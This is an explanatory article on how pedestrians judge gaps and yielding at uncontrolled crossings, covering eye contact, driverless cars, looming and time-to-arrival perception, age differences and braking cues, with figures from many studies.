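# How pedestrians judge whether an approaching car will yield, and what changes when no driver can be seen

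## The decision a pedestrian makes at the kerb

Pedestrians cross many roads at places where no traffic light stops the cars. At these uncontrolled crossings, marked or unmarked, they have to judge what an approaching car will do before stepping in front of it. Most of these encounters pass without incident, but when one goes wrong, the pedestrian gets hurt. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts 7,080 US pedestrians killed and more than 71,000 injured in 2024, in crashes of every type. Pedestrians' judgement has drawn more attention since cars with nobody in the driver's seat began to travel on public roads, because these cars have no driver for a pedestrian to look to for help.

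A woman walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second needs five seconds to cross a two-lane street about 7 metres wide. A car is approaching in the far lane at 30 miles per hour (a little over 13 metres per second). If the car is 100 metres away, it will take about seven and a half seconds to reach her path, so she has time to cross whether or not the driver intends to yield. If it is 50 metres away, it will arrive in under four seconds, while she is still in its lane, so she can go first only if the car slows down or stops.

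The pedestrian has to judge whether she has time to cross before the car arrives and, if not, whether it will yield. The time available depends on the car's distance and speed, and researchers use the term "gap acceptance" for the decision to cross in the space before the next car. Whether the car will yield depends on what a driver, or a piece of software, is about to do, which she cannot see directly. In practice the two judgements overlap, because a car that starts to brake will also take longer to arrive. She can also keep watching and change her mind until she steps out, or even afterwards.

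Yielding here means slowing or stopping so that a pedestrian can cross first. Motion cues come from the car's distance, speed, braking and position on the road. Driver cues include whether someone is at the wheel, where their head and eyes are pointing, and whether they wave. Eye contact strictly means that driver and pedestrian are looking at each other, although many experiments present only a driver whose head faces the pedestrian.

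Motion cues and driver cues carry different information. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the behaviour of road users by what an onlooker could infer from it. An onlooker can infer something about where a car is going to be when it slows, and something about what the driver has perceived when the driver looks towards the crossing. The difference matters to a pedestrian at the kerb because a driver can see her and still drive on. A wave is a clearer sign that the driver will yield than a look is, because it invites her to cross and implies that the driver will wait.

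The same framework helps clarify some confusing terminology. Many papers call motion cues "implicit communication" and contrast them with explicit signals such as gestures, headlight flashes and the horn. But Markkula and colleagues also class a driver's glance as implicit, since drivers turn their eyes to see as well as to show that they have seen. They add that an automated vehicle's sensors do not usually turn towards what they detect, so a pedestrian sees nothing equivalent to a turned head.

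### Why a right of way is not enough

In Illinois and Britain, drivers have a firm duty to yield only to pedestrians already in the road, so the woman at the kerb can't tell from the law whether an approaching car will stop for her. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Pedestrians' right-of-way at crosswalks*, where no signal is working, a driver must stop for someone in a crosswalk who is on the driver's half of the road or coming dangerously close to it from the other half. The same provision forbids pedestrians to leave the kerb suddenly when a vehicle is so near as to be an immediate hazard. Under Rule 19 in the Highway Code's *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)*, British drivers should give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing, a striped crossing without signals for pedestrians, but must give way only to people already on it.

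She also learns little from what drivers generally do. Li, Klavins and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections*, filmed 18 intersections without signals in Minnesota in the summer of 2021 and extracted 3,314 driver-pedestrian encounters. Drivers yielded in 40% of them, but the rate varied widely between sites. At the busiest site drivers yielded 70% of the time, while at two quiet sites, with 66 encounters in total, nobody yielded. The two busiest sites supplied 45% of the encounters, and without them the rate across the other sixteen works out at about 17%.

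Schneider, Sanatizadeh and colleagues (2019) observed drivers at 20 uncontrolled intersections in Milwaukee, on two-lane roads with speed limits of 25 or 30 miles per hour. During weekday afternoon peaks in the autumn of 2016, drivers yielded on 60 of 364 occasions, or 16%, though the rate at the best intersection was 60%. A pedestrian who knows the street may therefore have a better idea of her chances than a visitor would, but she still cannot tell from an average whether a particular driver will yield.

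Speed was the strongest predictor of yielding in the Minnesota data. In Li and colleagues' statistical model, each extra mile per hour was associated with about 21% lower odds of yielding. A faster car therefore leaves the pedestrian less time and is also less likely to give way. However, the team measured speed at the intersection itself, so part of the association may come from drivers who had already begun to slow for the pedestrian. Speed is still a useful sign for the pedestrian, whether it caused the driver's decision or resulted from it.

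### The official advice to make eye contact

American safety bodies have long told pedestrians to look at the driver as well as the car. In an undated leaflet, NHTSA tells them never to assume a driver sees them and to make eye contact as drivers approach. In December 2020, the agency's *Pedestrian Safety* page had nearly the same wording and gave the purpose of eye contact as "to make sure you are seen".

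NHTSA's current wording is more guarded. As of December 2026, the agency advises pedestrians not to rely on others for their safety, to make eye contact "when possible", and then to "wait for a clear, complete stop before crossing". Pedestrians who follow this advice still try to make eye contact, but they now also wait for the car to stop, which is a motion cue.

In a separate, stricter list of tips for children, NHTSA warns that if you can't see the driver, the driver can't see you, and tells them to wait until they can make eye contact and the driver has stopped the car. A child who took this literally would never cross in front of a driverless car, even if it had stopped. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Safety Tips for Pedestrians* also recommends making eye contact with the driver: "don't just look at the vehicle".

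None of the 35 rules for pedestrians in Britain's Highway Code mentions eye contact. Under these rules, pedestrians should stand where drivers can see them, wait for a safe gap, remember that a distant vehicle may be approaching very quickly, and check at any crossing that the traffic has stopped.

All of this is advice about what pedestrians should do, so it is poor evidence of how they actually decide. Researchers disagree about what information pedestrians use.

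### Two accounts of what pedestrians rely on

On one account, the driver is a key cue. *Ghost Driver*, a field study at Stanford University by Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, describes an encounter with an ordinary car as a sequence. The pedestrian and car approach, the pedestrian makes eye contact, the driver returns it, the driver indicates whether he or she will give way, and one waits while the other goes. Without a driver, the sequence should break at the eye contact. Before the field test, the team predicted that pedestrians would try to repair it by searching for a driver or staring at the place where one should be.

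Part of the evidence cited for the importance of eye contact comes from an experiment in which pedestrians got more approaching drivers to stop by staring at them. The experiment shows how a pedestrian's look affects the driver, but not whether the pedestrian learns anything when the driver looks back. The two are easy to confuse when people say that eye contact "matters".

On the other account, motion is nearly always enough. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer reviewed a decade of research on automated vehicles and the people around them, and identified as a key finding that road users rely mainly on movement to decide whether to yield. On this view, a pedestrian crosses when she sees the car slow down. The driver's face adds little, partly because she can often judge the car's movement from further away than she can make out a face.

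Lee and Domeyer also report that road users exchange explicit signals more often as they get closer to one another, which suggests that the driver may matter late in an encounter. The view that the driver is a key cue and the view that the car's motion is enough can both explain the easy cases, in which a car clearly brakes early or passes without slowing. They predict different behaviour when no driver can be seen but the car moves exactly as before. If the driver is a key cue, pedestrians should cross later, less often, or with more hesitation. If motion is enough, little should change, except perhaps where the motion itself is hard to read, as when a car creeps forward or stands still for no obvious reason.

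### Cars with and without somebody at the wheel

Whether an automated car needs a driver depends on its level of automation. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* divides driving systems by how much they leave to a person. At Level 3 the system drives, but somebody must be available to take over on request. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited service area, and Level 5 needs none on any road. According to NHTSA, even the most advanced automation that consumers can buy requires the driver's full attention, so a privately owned car that is steering itself should have a person behind the wheel who is watching the road. At Level 3 that person may properly be looking at something else, so a pedestrian learns little about what the car will do from whether they make eye contact.

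For now, cars with an empty driver's seat are mainly robotaxis, which are automated cars for hire. By August 2026, fully self-driving robotaxis had arrived, but only in some cities (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026, *Are robotaxis finally here?*). Companies often start with a human supervisor on board and remove them later. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was about to do this in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). Tesla's fleet in Austin also appeared to be running without supervision by August (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

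These cars do not all look alike from the kerb. Loynds (2026), in *What's The Difference Between A Tesla Cybercab And A Robotaxi?*, describes Tesla's Model Y Robotaxis as ordinary cars with steering wheels, and the Cybercab as a two-seater without one. Everyone in a Cybercab is a passenger, even someone sitting where a driver would be. A pedestrian could mistake that passenger for a driver and wait for a nod, which would not show whether the car will yield.

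### How researchers study the decision

Researchers who watch real streets see people take real risks for their own reasons, but they cannot change one cue while holding the others constant, and they cannot see intentions. Markkula and colleagues give the example of a car that passes a waiting pedestrian at a steady speed. Someone on the pavement cannot tell whether the driver never noticed the pedestrian or noticed and then deliberately looked away to show that the car would not yield.

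Video tasks allow much tighter control. Participants watch a filmed or animated car approach and press a button when they would cross, so a researcher can show everyone the same approach and change only the driver. But participants don't step into a road, and the screen may make the driver easier or harder to see than a real person behind a windscreen.

In virtual reality, participants wear a headset and walk across a simulated street while researchers record when they set off and how fast they go. Because a mistake can't injure them, participants may be bolder than they would be on a real street. The image also has to be sharp enough to show the driver. *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that checked this by having participants press a button at the end to confirm whether a driver was in the car.

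In hidden-driver studies, a concealed person drives a real car on a real road. Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford dressed their driver in a costume shaped like a car seat, with see-through fabric over the face, and added dummy sensors and stickers to the car. This method comes closest to meeting a driverless car by surprise. But it is hard to repeat exactly because a person is still driving, and the team found it difficult to bring the car to the crossing just as a pedestrian arrived.

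People also have to notice that the seat is empty. In one hidden-driver study that Lee and Domeyer describe, 30% of cyclists noticed the missing driver unprompted, and 98% did once the experimenters asked. If most people never look, an experiment that finds no change in their behaviour doesn't show that they can do without a driver. Lee and Domeyer also note that studies which primed participants to think about automated vehicles tended to find that they behaved differently, while studies without this priming often found no difference, so some of the effect may come from the priming.

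How safe pedestrians feel and whether they cross are separate outcomes, and one can change without the other. In the virtual reality study that Merat and colleagues describe, participants met a car approaching at 30 miles per hour with an attentive driver, a driver looking down, or no driver. Their crossing behaviour did not differ between the three conditions, but their questionnaire answers about risk and how much control they felt they had did differ. Someone may dislike walking in front of an empty car and still set off at the same moment as usual, so a finding about comfort is not evidence of how pedestrians behave.

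## Judging whether there is time to cross

The woman at the kerb needs to know how many seconds an approaching car will take to reach her path if it keeps its speed. Researchers call this the time to arrival, and it equals the car's distance from her path divided by its speed. If this time is comfortably longer than the five seconds she needs to cross, she can go whether or not the driver intends to yield.

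A pedestrian sees the image of an approaching car grow, but she cannot directly measure the car's distance or speed. Most explanations of how people judge traffic start from the size of that image and how fast it grows.

### The image of an approaching car

A car's visual angle is the angle its width takes up in a pedestrian's view. When the car is some way off, this angle in radians is close to the car's width divided by its distance (one radian is about 57 degrees). A pedestrian who knows roughly how wide cars are could estimate the distance from the angle, but she could not estimate the car's speed from a single glimpse.

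Looming is the growth of the image as the car approaches. The angle grows at a rate of approximately

looming rate ≈ width × speed ÷ distance²

A high looming rate means that something large, close or fast is approaching, so it is a useful warning. But a pedestrian cannot work out the arrival time from it alone, because it depends on the vehicle's size, distance and speed. A bus looms faster than a motorcycle at the same distance and speed, even though both will arrive at the same moment.

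Dividing the visual angle by the looming rate gives a quantity called tau. The width cancels out, leaving distance divided by speed, which is the time to arrival. A pedestrian who could perceive tau would know how long she had without knowing the car's size, distance or speed. Wann, Poulter and Purcell note in *Reduced Sensitivity to Visual Looming Inflates the Risk Posed by Speeding Vehicles* that psychologists have done a great deal of research on how adults use tau.

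Tau is accurate only while the car keeps a constant speed, and pedestrians can use it only if they can see the car's image growing. According to *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), people perceive that a vehicle is approaching once its looming rate reaches a certain threshold. Below that threshold, the car appears to be standing still.

The table compares what a pedestrian sees when a car 1.8 metres wide is four seconds away from her, travelling at 30 km/h and at 60 km/h.

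| | 30 km/h | 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 33 m | 67 m |
| Visual angle | 3.09° | 1.55° |
| Looming rate | 0.77° per second | 0.39° per second |
| Tau | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |

Over the next half-second both images grow by a seventh, so tau is the same for both. But the slower car's image widens by 0.44 degrees, and the faster car's by only 0.22. If the pedestrian responds to the amount of growth rather than the proportion, the faster car will seem less urgent, even though she has the same time to get out of its way.

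The same thing happens at other speeds. Because distance is speed multiplied by time to arrival, the looming rate also equals width ÷ (speed × time²). For any given time, doubling the speed halves the looming rate.

Comparing the two cars is a way to test which cue people use. Suppose a pedestrian will cross only if the 30 km/h car is at least four seconds away. If she judges by time, she will also want four seconds in front of the 60 km/h car. If she judges by looming, she will accept any rate up to 0.77 degrees per second, which the faster car reaches when it is 2.8 seconds away. If she judges by distance alone, she will accept 33 metres, which the faster car covers in two seconds. Looming and distance could both explain why people often accept shorter times in front of faster cars, but distance predicts a larger effect.

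### How short a gap people accept

The same pedestrian may accept a four-second gap once and refuse it the next time, so researchers usually fit a curve to each person's choices and find the gap that he or she would accept half the time. As gaps get longer than this, the person switches from mostly waiting to mostly crossing.

Petzoldt (2014), in *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates*, recounts that Cohen, Dearnaley and Hansel watched pedestrians at a crossing in 1955. About half would accept a gap of four to five seconds, and virtually nobody crossed when the gap was 2.5 seconds or less.

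Brewer, Fitzpatrick and colleagues collected data at 42 sites in seven US states for *Exploration of Pedestrian Gap-Acceptance Behavior at Selected Locations* (2006). They concentrated on 11 approaches, each with at least 20 crossings in which the pedestrian had first rejected a gap. The 85th percentile accepted gap, the length that 85% of accepted gaps did not exceed, ranged from 5.3 to 9.4 seconds across these approaches and tended to be longer where people had further to walk.

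The gap at which people switch from waiting to crossing must be shorter than those figures, which lie near the top of the range of gaps that people took. That range includes long, comfortable gaps that hardly anyone would refuse. Brewer and colleagues also saw pedestrians set off before every lane was clear, expecting the later lanes to empty as they walked. Researchers call this a "rolling gap". Someone crossing a wide road therefore does not necessarily need one gap long enough for the whole width.

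In *Elderly Pedestrians' Visual Timing Strategies in a Simulated Street-Crossing Situation*, Cavallo, Lobjois and colleagues had 78 people walk across a 4.2-metre-wide strip of floor between two cars projected on screens. The cars travelled at 40 or 60 km/h, one to seven seconds apart. The switching point averaged 3.74 seconds at 40 km/h and 3.18 seconds at 60 km/h.

These gaps are surprisingly short, given that the participants took more than four seconds to reach the far pavement. They made up the difference by setting off about a second before the first car had finished passing. The time a pedestrian has to cross therefore depends on when they set off as well as on the gap between the cars, and someone who waits for the first car to pass needs a longer gap.

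Newer work puts the switching point a little higher. In *Crossing in the dark*, published in January 2026, Lee, Madigan and colleagues had 46 people decide whether to cross between two simulated cars travelling at 25 or 30 miles per hour. When the second car did not slow down, participants crossed in 14% of the three-second gaps and 56% of the five-second gaps. But the second car braked in half of the main trials, so participants who waited had a good chance of seeing it stop for them. This may have made them less willing to cross than they would be in traffic that never yields.

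In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) surveyed 603 people using virtual reality videos of automated lorries driving in convoy. On average, participants watched five gaps before starting to cross, and the gap they accepted was 5.35 seconds long. Because this figure is an average of accepted gaps, it is probably longer than the shortest gap they would have taken.

On a single lane or a narrow road, the shortest gap in traffic that most people will accept seems to be between three and five seconds. Wider roads require longer gaps. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), a virtual reality study, found that people accepted shorter gaps under time pressure and waited for longer ones when the vehicles were larger.

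The effect of vehicle size is slight evidence that pedestrians use looming. A lorry 2.5 metres wide, four seconds away at 30 km/h, looms at 1.07 degrees per second, against 0.77 for the car, although tau is the same for both. But people may also give lorries more room because being hit by one is worse. Petzoldt also raises this possibility, and the gap-acceptance results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

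### The dispute over distance and time

Researchers have argued about what pedestrians judge since at least 1953. In that year R. L. Moore, whose work Petzoldt summarises, reported on people crossing in front of cars about 60 feet (18 metres) away. Around 75% crossed if the car was doing 5 to 10 miles per hour, but only 25% did at 20 to 25. Moore concluded that they were concerned mainly with time. Petzoldt points out that Moore never reported the times themselves. Still, if distance were all that mattered, the two percentages should have been about the same. (A car crawling along at 5 miles per hour may also look as though it is about to stop, which would exaggerate the difference.)

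Oxley, Ihsen and colleagues (2005) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crossing roads safely*. In two experiments on a simulated road with people aged 30 to 45, 60 to 69 and over 75, they found that all three groups chose gaps based mainly on the car's distance and less on its time of arrival.

Lobjois and Cavallo (2007), in *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, concluded that people may use either time or distance to judge a gap, depending on the task and on their own abilities. In their first experiment, participants had limited time to decide, and every age group accepted shorter time gaps in front of faster cars. They made many unsafe choices at the high speed and missed many chances to cross at the low one. In the second experiment, which had no time limit, younger people chose the same time gap whatever the speed, while older people still accepted shorter gaps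 as speed rose.

This makes sense if a pedestrian can judge distance at a glance but needs longer to see how fast the car's image is growing. Someone under pressure would then rely on distance.

Petzoldt suspected that people were trying to judge time but getting it wrong. In his first experiment, 48 students (after exclusions) watched three-second clips of a simulated car approaching at 30 or 50 km/h. The screen went blank when the car was between one and five seconds away. In one task, the students pressed a key to say whether they would have crossed at that moment. In the other, they pressed the space bar when they thought the car would have arrived.

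On average, they switched from waiting to crossing at a gap of 3.57 seconds (about 30 metres) for the slower car and 2.98 seconds (about 41 metres) for the faster one. This counts against the view that they relied on distance, because someone using distance alone would have accepted the same distance at both speeds.

The students also thought that the faster car would take longer to arrive than the slower one when the real time was the same. When Petzoldt replaced the real times with each student's own estimates, the effect of speed almost disappeared, with average switching points of 3.80 and 3.70 seconds. Based on their own estimates, the students wanted about the same amount of time to cross in front of either car.

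Petzoldt's result is neat but not conclusive. The estimates varied so much that he could not rule out a remaining difference of half a second, nearly as large as the effect he wanted to explain. The estimates also predicted the students' individual choices less well than the real times did. In his second experiment, which used film of a real car, the effect of speed shrank to less than a sixth of its original statistical size but did not disappear.

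His figures can also be compared with the rules worked out above. Starting from 3.57 seconds at 30 km/h, someone who judged purely by looming would accept about 2.8 seconds at 50 km/h, and someone who judged purely by distance about 2.1. Someone who judged purely by time would still accept 3.57. The students averaged 2.98 seconds, which is closest to the looming figure but slightly above it. The same calculation for Cavallo and colleagues' participants gives roughly 3.1 seconds for looming and 2.5 for distance, and they averaged 3.18. A mix of people using time and people using distance could produce similar averages, so the match does not prove that anyone was responding to looming.

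Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model*, tested looming more directly. According to Ye and colleagues, 60 people encountered pairs of simulated automated vehicles at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with gaps of two to five seconds. They accepted shorter gaps at higher speeds, and looming could largely explain this pattern. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, add that the looming model fitted people's choices better than earlier models based on the gap alone. They also question whether the effect of speed is a mistake, because their own computer model produces it as a sensible response to blurry vision.

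At a given distance, a faster car leaves less time and people are less willing to cross, but at a given time gap it is further away and they are more willing. Ye and colleagues' review lists several studies, many of them on real streets, in which people were less likely to accept a gap when vehicles were approaching faster. The list includes Petzoldt's paper, although his students accepted shorter times at the higher speed. These findings are consistent if the gaps in the review are in metres.

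When Lee and colleagues asked their 46 participants what information they had used, 33 mentioned speed, 24 distance and 17 the gap. Only three mentioned time to arrival. These answers do not settle which information pedestrians use, because people may use a quantity they cannot name, and nobody is likely to report a looming rate.

The evidence suggests that people try to judge time but do it imperfectly, and that they rely more on distance when they are rushed or find the car's movement hard to see. These errors make it more dangerous to cross in front of faster cars. In Cavallo and colleagues' experiment, the average safety margin (the time between a participant reaching the far pavement and the second car arriving) fell from 2.08 seconds at 40 km/h to 1.51 seconds at 60 km/h. The share of crossings with a margin under 1.5 seconds, which the researchers counted as unsafe, rose from 30% to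 51%. Participants were also too cautious with the slower cars. At 40 km/h, they would have had time to cross in 26% of the gaps they refused, compared with 8.5% at 60 km/h.

These numbers are better for comparing speeds than for predicting what pedestrians do on a street, because nobody in these simulations could be hurt. Petzoldt's students only pressed a button, and he notes that people tend to choose more cautiously when they have to walk.

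### Older adults

Older people usually need longer to cross. In Cavallo and colleagues' study, participants in their twenties took 4.06 seconds, those in their sixties 4.31, and those in their seventies 4.56. The two older groups also tended to accept gaps about a third of a second longer, though this difference was not statistically significant. Averaged over both speeds, their safety margins were about the same as the youngest group's.

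The older groups accepted gaps 0.72 seconds shorter when cars travelled at 60 km/h instead of 40 km/h, and their share of unsafe crossings rose by 26 percentage points. Speed made no significant difference to either measure for the younger group. The researchers think this is because people become less sensitive to motion as they age, especially slow motion, and the image of a distant car grows very slowly. Older pedestrians may therefore judge by the car's distance instead of its movement.

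Petzoldt's second experiment gives a different explanation for a similar pattern. With the car at 30 km/h, people aged 65 to 80 wanted about 1.6 seconds more than people aged 20 to 45 before they would cross. At 50 km/h the difference almost disappeared.

The older participants also expected the cars to arrive sooner than the younger participants did. By their own estimates, they accepted tighter gaps than the younger group. Their caution with the slower car seems to have come from misjudging how long they had, so they could not count on it at higher speeds. In line with this, Petzoldt cites an experiment by Dommes and Cavallo in which people with more distorted estimates of arrival time also made more unsafe crossing decisions.

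Older pedestrians try to compensate for walking more slowly. *The effects of aging on street-crossing behavior*, a study with an interactive crossing task, found that they chose longer gaps and set off sooner. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 experiment, when participants crossed in front of cars that did not slow, those aged 64 to 77 started 0.44 seconds after the first car had passed, compared with 0.50 seconds for those aged 18 to 35. This 0.06-second difference is too small to make up for the extra half second they took to walk across. The same experiment found no significant effect of age on whether people crossed, but with only 17 older participants, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

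In *The impact of perceptual complexity on road crossing decisions*, older adults generally chose when to cross as safely as younger ones, even with traffic coming from both directions. Everyone did worse when fast cars or an obstructed view left less time to decide, especially the older participants. Oxley and colleagues likewise found that many people over 75 chose gaps that were too short, although they could apparently process a car's distance and speed when given enough time.

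On real streets, older people do seem to take longer to look. In *Agreeing To Cross*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) analysed video clips from about 240 hours of driving, mostly in Ukraine and Canada. Older pedestrians looked at the traffic for about a second longer than other people before crossing. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that second, so the extra looking time uses up part of the gap.

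### Children

Children have trouble with the earlier step of seeing that the car is coming closer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Kids and Traffic* describes how Wann's team tested this. Children and adults saw images of a car, either straight ahead or slightly to one side, and reported whether the image had expanded or stayed the same size. The team varied the car's size and speed and allowed for how fast each participant walked.

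Sensitivity to looming improved markedly with age. *30 MPH Traffic Is Too Fast For Children To Judge Accurately*, the university's account in New Urban Network, reports that primary school children's judgements became unreliable when a car five seconds away was going faster than 20 miles per hour. A car 1.8 metres wide and five seconds away looms at about 0.46 degrees per second at 20 miles per hour, but at only 0.23 at 40 miles per hour. The faster car, which would do more harm, may therefore not seem to a child to be approaching.

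Wann's test measured what children could see, and a child who cannot detect the growth might still decide to wait. But studies of crossing decisions also find that children take more risks. In *Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations*, children under 11 made riskier decisions in shorter gaps than older children and adults did. Their gaze wandered more widely, and they looked more at things unrelated to crossing. Their eyes also tended to follow the nearest cars, which often no longer matter.

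Children also need the motor skills to act on their judgement in time. The University of Iowa's *New research shows perceptual judgment, motor skills not fully developed* reports that both perceptual judgement and motor skills mature at about age 14. Adults can use nearly the whole gap by stepping out the moment a car has passed, and Cavallo and colleagues' participants stepped out even earlier. A young child who picks the same gap but starts late has less time left to cross.

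## Recognising that a car is slowing down to yield

When the gap is too short, a pedestrian can go first only if the car yields. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants who had encountered automated vehicles rated yielding behaviour as the most important cue for their crossing decisions, just ahead of speed. Pedestrians have to infer that a car is yielding from a change in its speed, which could have another cause.

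A pedestrian usually expects a car that is not going to yield to keep its speed. She notices a difference only if the car slows down enough, and for long enough. Even then, she has to decide whether it is slowing for her or for something else, such as a red light or a parking space.

### How hard a car has to brake

To stop before it reaches her path, a car has to lose all its speed in the distance that is left. If it brakes evenly, it needs a deceleration of

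required deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

This is because a car that brakes evenly to a stop averages half its starting speed, so it takes twice as long to cover the distance as it would without braking. At 30 km/h, a car 20 metres away takes 4.8 seconds to stop and must slow by about 1.7 metres per second every second (1.7 m/s²). At 50 km/h, it has only 2.9 seconds and must slow at 4.8 m/s².

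| Distance from the pedestrian's path | Deceleration needed from 30 km/h | Deceleration needed from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.9 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.7 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 3.5 m/s² | 9.6 m/s² |

A driver who delays braking until the distance has halved has to brake twice as hard to stop in time. At 50 km/h, most cars could barely stop within 10 metres, even on a dry road.

Nobody does this sum at the kerb, but the growing image of the car contains a shortcut. Tau, the visual estimate of time to arrival, falls by one second every second while the car keeps its speed. If the car brakes just hard enough to stop at her path, tau falls half as fast. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, give the general rule:

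rate of change of tau = (distance × deceleration ÷ speed²) − 1

A value of −1 means the car is not braking. At −0.5 or above, it is braking hard enough to stop in time. If the car doing 30 km/h at 20 metres brakes at only 1 m/s², the value is about −0.7. The car is slowing, but it will still be doing nearly 20 km/h when it reaches her path. It is uncertain whether pedestrians use this quantity. Tian and colleagues call tau a contentious cue and did not test its effect on crossing.

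Some drivers brake much harder than they need to. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) traced 284 vehicles on real streets until a pedestrian stepped into their path. In 34% of cases, the driver slowed so much that the time to arrival increased before the pedestrian stepped out. By the rule above, this takes more than twice the braking needed to stop at the pedestrian's path. The other drivers may have slowed less or not at all, but pedestrians still crossed in front of them.

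### Noticing the change in speed

A braking car is still getting closer, so its image keeps growing. The pedestrian has to notice that it is growing more slowly than it would at a steady speed. People are not very good at this. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) account for this difficulty in their simulated pedestrian because they consider humans relatively insensitive to acceleration.

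In *A drift-diffusion model to explain vehicle deceleration detection of vulnerable road users*, Trommler, Ackermann and Krems showed 62 people videos of a car approaching at 20 or 40 km/h. The car kept its speed, braked gently at 1.5 m/s² or braked hard at 3.5 m/s², and participants pressed a button once they had decided whether it was braking. They took longer to decide about the faster car in every condition and were worse at detecting its braking, especially when it was gentle. Braking at 1.5 m/s² takes 5.4 km/h off a car's speed each second, which is 27% of 20 km/h but only 13.5% of 40 km/h.

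The team then fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The person answers when the total reaches one of two limits, "braking" or "not braking". When the faster car braked gently, the evidence in the fitted model tended to point the wrong way, towards "not braking". The total also started slightly nearer to "not braking" for the faster car, with no such bias for the slower one. These preliminary estimates suggest that people expect a fast car to carry on and need stronger evidence to change their minds.

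Trommler and colleagues summarise earlier video experiments by Ackermann and others, in which many participants missed the braking altogether when a car travelling at 40 km/h braked late and gently. At 20 km/h, people reacted faster when the braking was harder or began later. The researchers timed reactions from the moment the braking began, so someone who reacts quickly to late braking may still notice it later in the approach.

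Braking briefly may have no effect on other road users. Lee and Domeyer describe a driving simulator study in which automated cars slowed briefly to signal their intentions to drivers who wanted to overtake. The slowing had no detectable effect on the gaps that drivers accepted or on how fast they responded, perhaps because they could not perceive such small changes in the simulator.

### Why a slow car seems to be yielding

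Pedestrians often take low speed itself as a sign of yielding. Tian and colleagues tested this with 30 people in a room with a road projected on its walls and floor. A car with no driver approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting three or six seconds away. It kept its speed, braked from the start, or braked later and harder. In one task, participants walked across the road if they wanted to. In the other, they watched part of the approach and judged whether the car was stopping or passing.

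Participants often thought a car travelling at a steady 25 km/h was stopping for them. After watching it for only 1 to 1.4 seconds, nearly 90% made this mistake when the car started six seconds away, and 65% did when it started three seconds away. Fewer made it after seeing more of the approach, but a pedestrian who acts on a first impression could step in front of a car that isn't going to stop.

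In gap acceptance, people are more willing to cross in front of a faster car at a given time gap. Tian and colleagues found this pattern among participants who set off early. The effect reversed among those who waited until the car was close, with more setting off before it had stopped if it had approached slowly.

The formula for required deceleration helps explain the reversal. A car doing 50 km/h at 20 metres has to brake very hard to stop in time, so if it shows no sign of braking, it will probably pass. A car doing 30 km/h at the same distance can still stop comfortably. A yielding car will also be slow by the time it gets close. If it brakes evenly at 2 m/s² to stop at the pedestrian's path, it will be doing 32 km/h at 20 metres and 23 km/h at 10. A pedestrian who glances up when it is 10 metres away cannot tell it from a car that has been doing 23 km/h all along.

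It is often reasonable to assume that a slow car will yield, since slower drivers in the Minnesota observations yielded more often. The assumption is wrong when a driver is travelling slowly but not slowing down to yield.

Tian and colleagues also found that many people didn't wait to see whether the car was braking. When the car started six seconds away, they set off early in 31 to 44 of the 60 trials in each condition, and the car's braking made no significant difference. They seem to have judged the gap alone. Most of the others waited until the car had stopped or nearly stopped. Between those two points, the gap was shrinking and the car was still moving fast enough to be dangerous, so neither cue made it clearly safe to go.

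### Braking early and stopping short

A driver can make yielding easier to recognise by braking early. When the car in Tian and colleagues' experiment started six seconds away at 40 km/h, the early-braking version slowed at just under 1 m/s² throughout. The late-braking version kept its speed for 3.4 seconds and then slowed at 2.3 m/s². Across the experiment, participants were better at recognising that the early-braking car was yielding, even though it braked less hard. More of the participants who had waited also set off before the early-braking car stopped, whereas they tended to wait for the late-braking car to stop completely.

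The researchers suggest that people accumulate evidence over time, and early braking gives them more of it. Participants also had longer to watch the early-braking car, because the clips ended at set distances. By the end of the second clip they had watched it for 7 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds for the late-braking car. A pedestrian on a street would also have longer to watch a car that braked early.

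This fits Trommler and colleagues' finding that people are slow to notice gentle braking. If the driver starts braking early enough, the pedestrian has time to notice before the car arrives. The disadvantage is that the car takes longer to stop. In the example above, the early-braking car took 11.6 seconds and the late-braking car took 8.2.

Drivers can also stop well short of the crossing. According to Wang and colleagues, Domeyer and others (2019) reported that this "short-stopping" makes pedestrians more confident that the driver means to yield, and Risto and others (2017) linked how far away a car stops to pedestrians' willingness to cross.

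Wang and colleagues used data from a virtual reality experiment in which 20 people pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. In some trials, a car doing 50 km/h braked from about 32 metres away and stopped either 4 or 8 metres from the participant. The nearer stop required braking at 3.5 m/s² and the further one 4.1 m/s². This small difference in braking produces a large difference in speed near the crossing. At 10 metres from the pedestrian, the car making the nearer stop would still be doing 23 km/h, and the car making the further stop about 14 km/h. Stopping further away therefore gives the pedestrian a clearer sign that the car is yielding before it has stopped, as well as more room afterwards. Wang and colleagues' computer model, which learned when to cross from blurred visual information, also crossed earlier when the car stopped further away.

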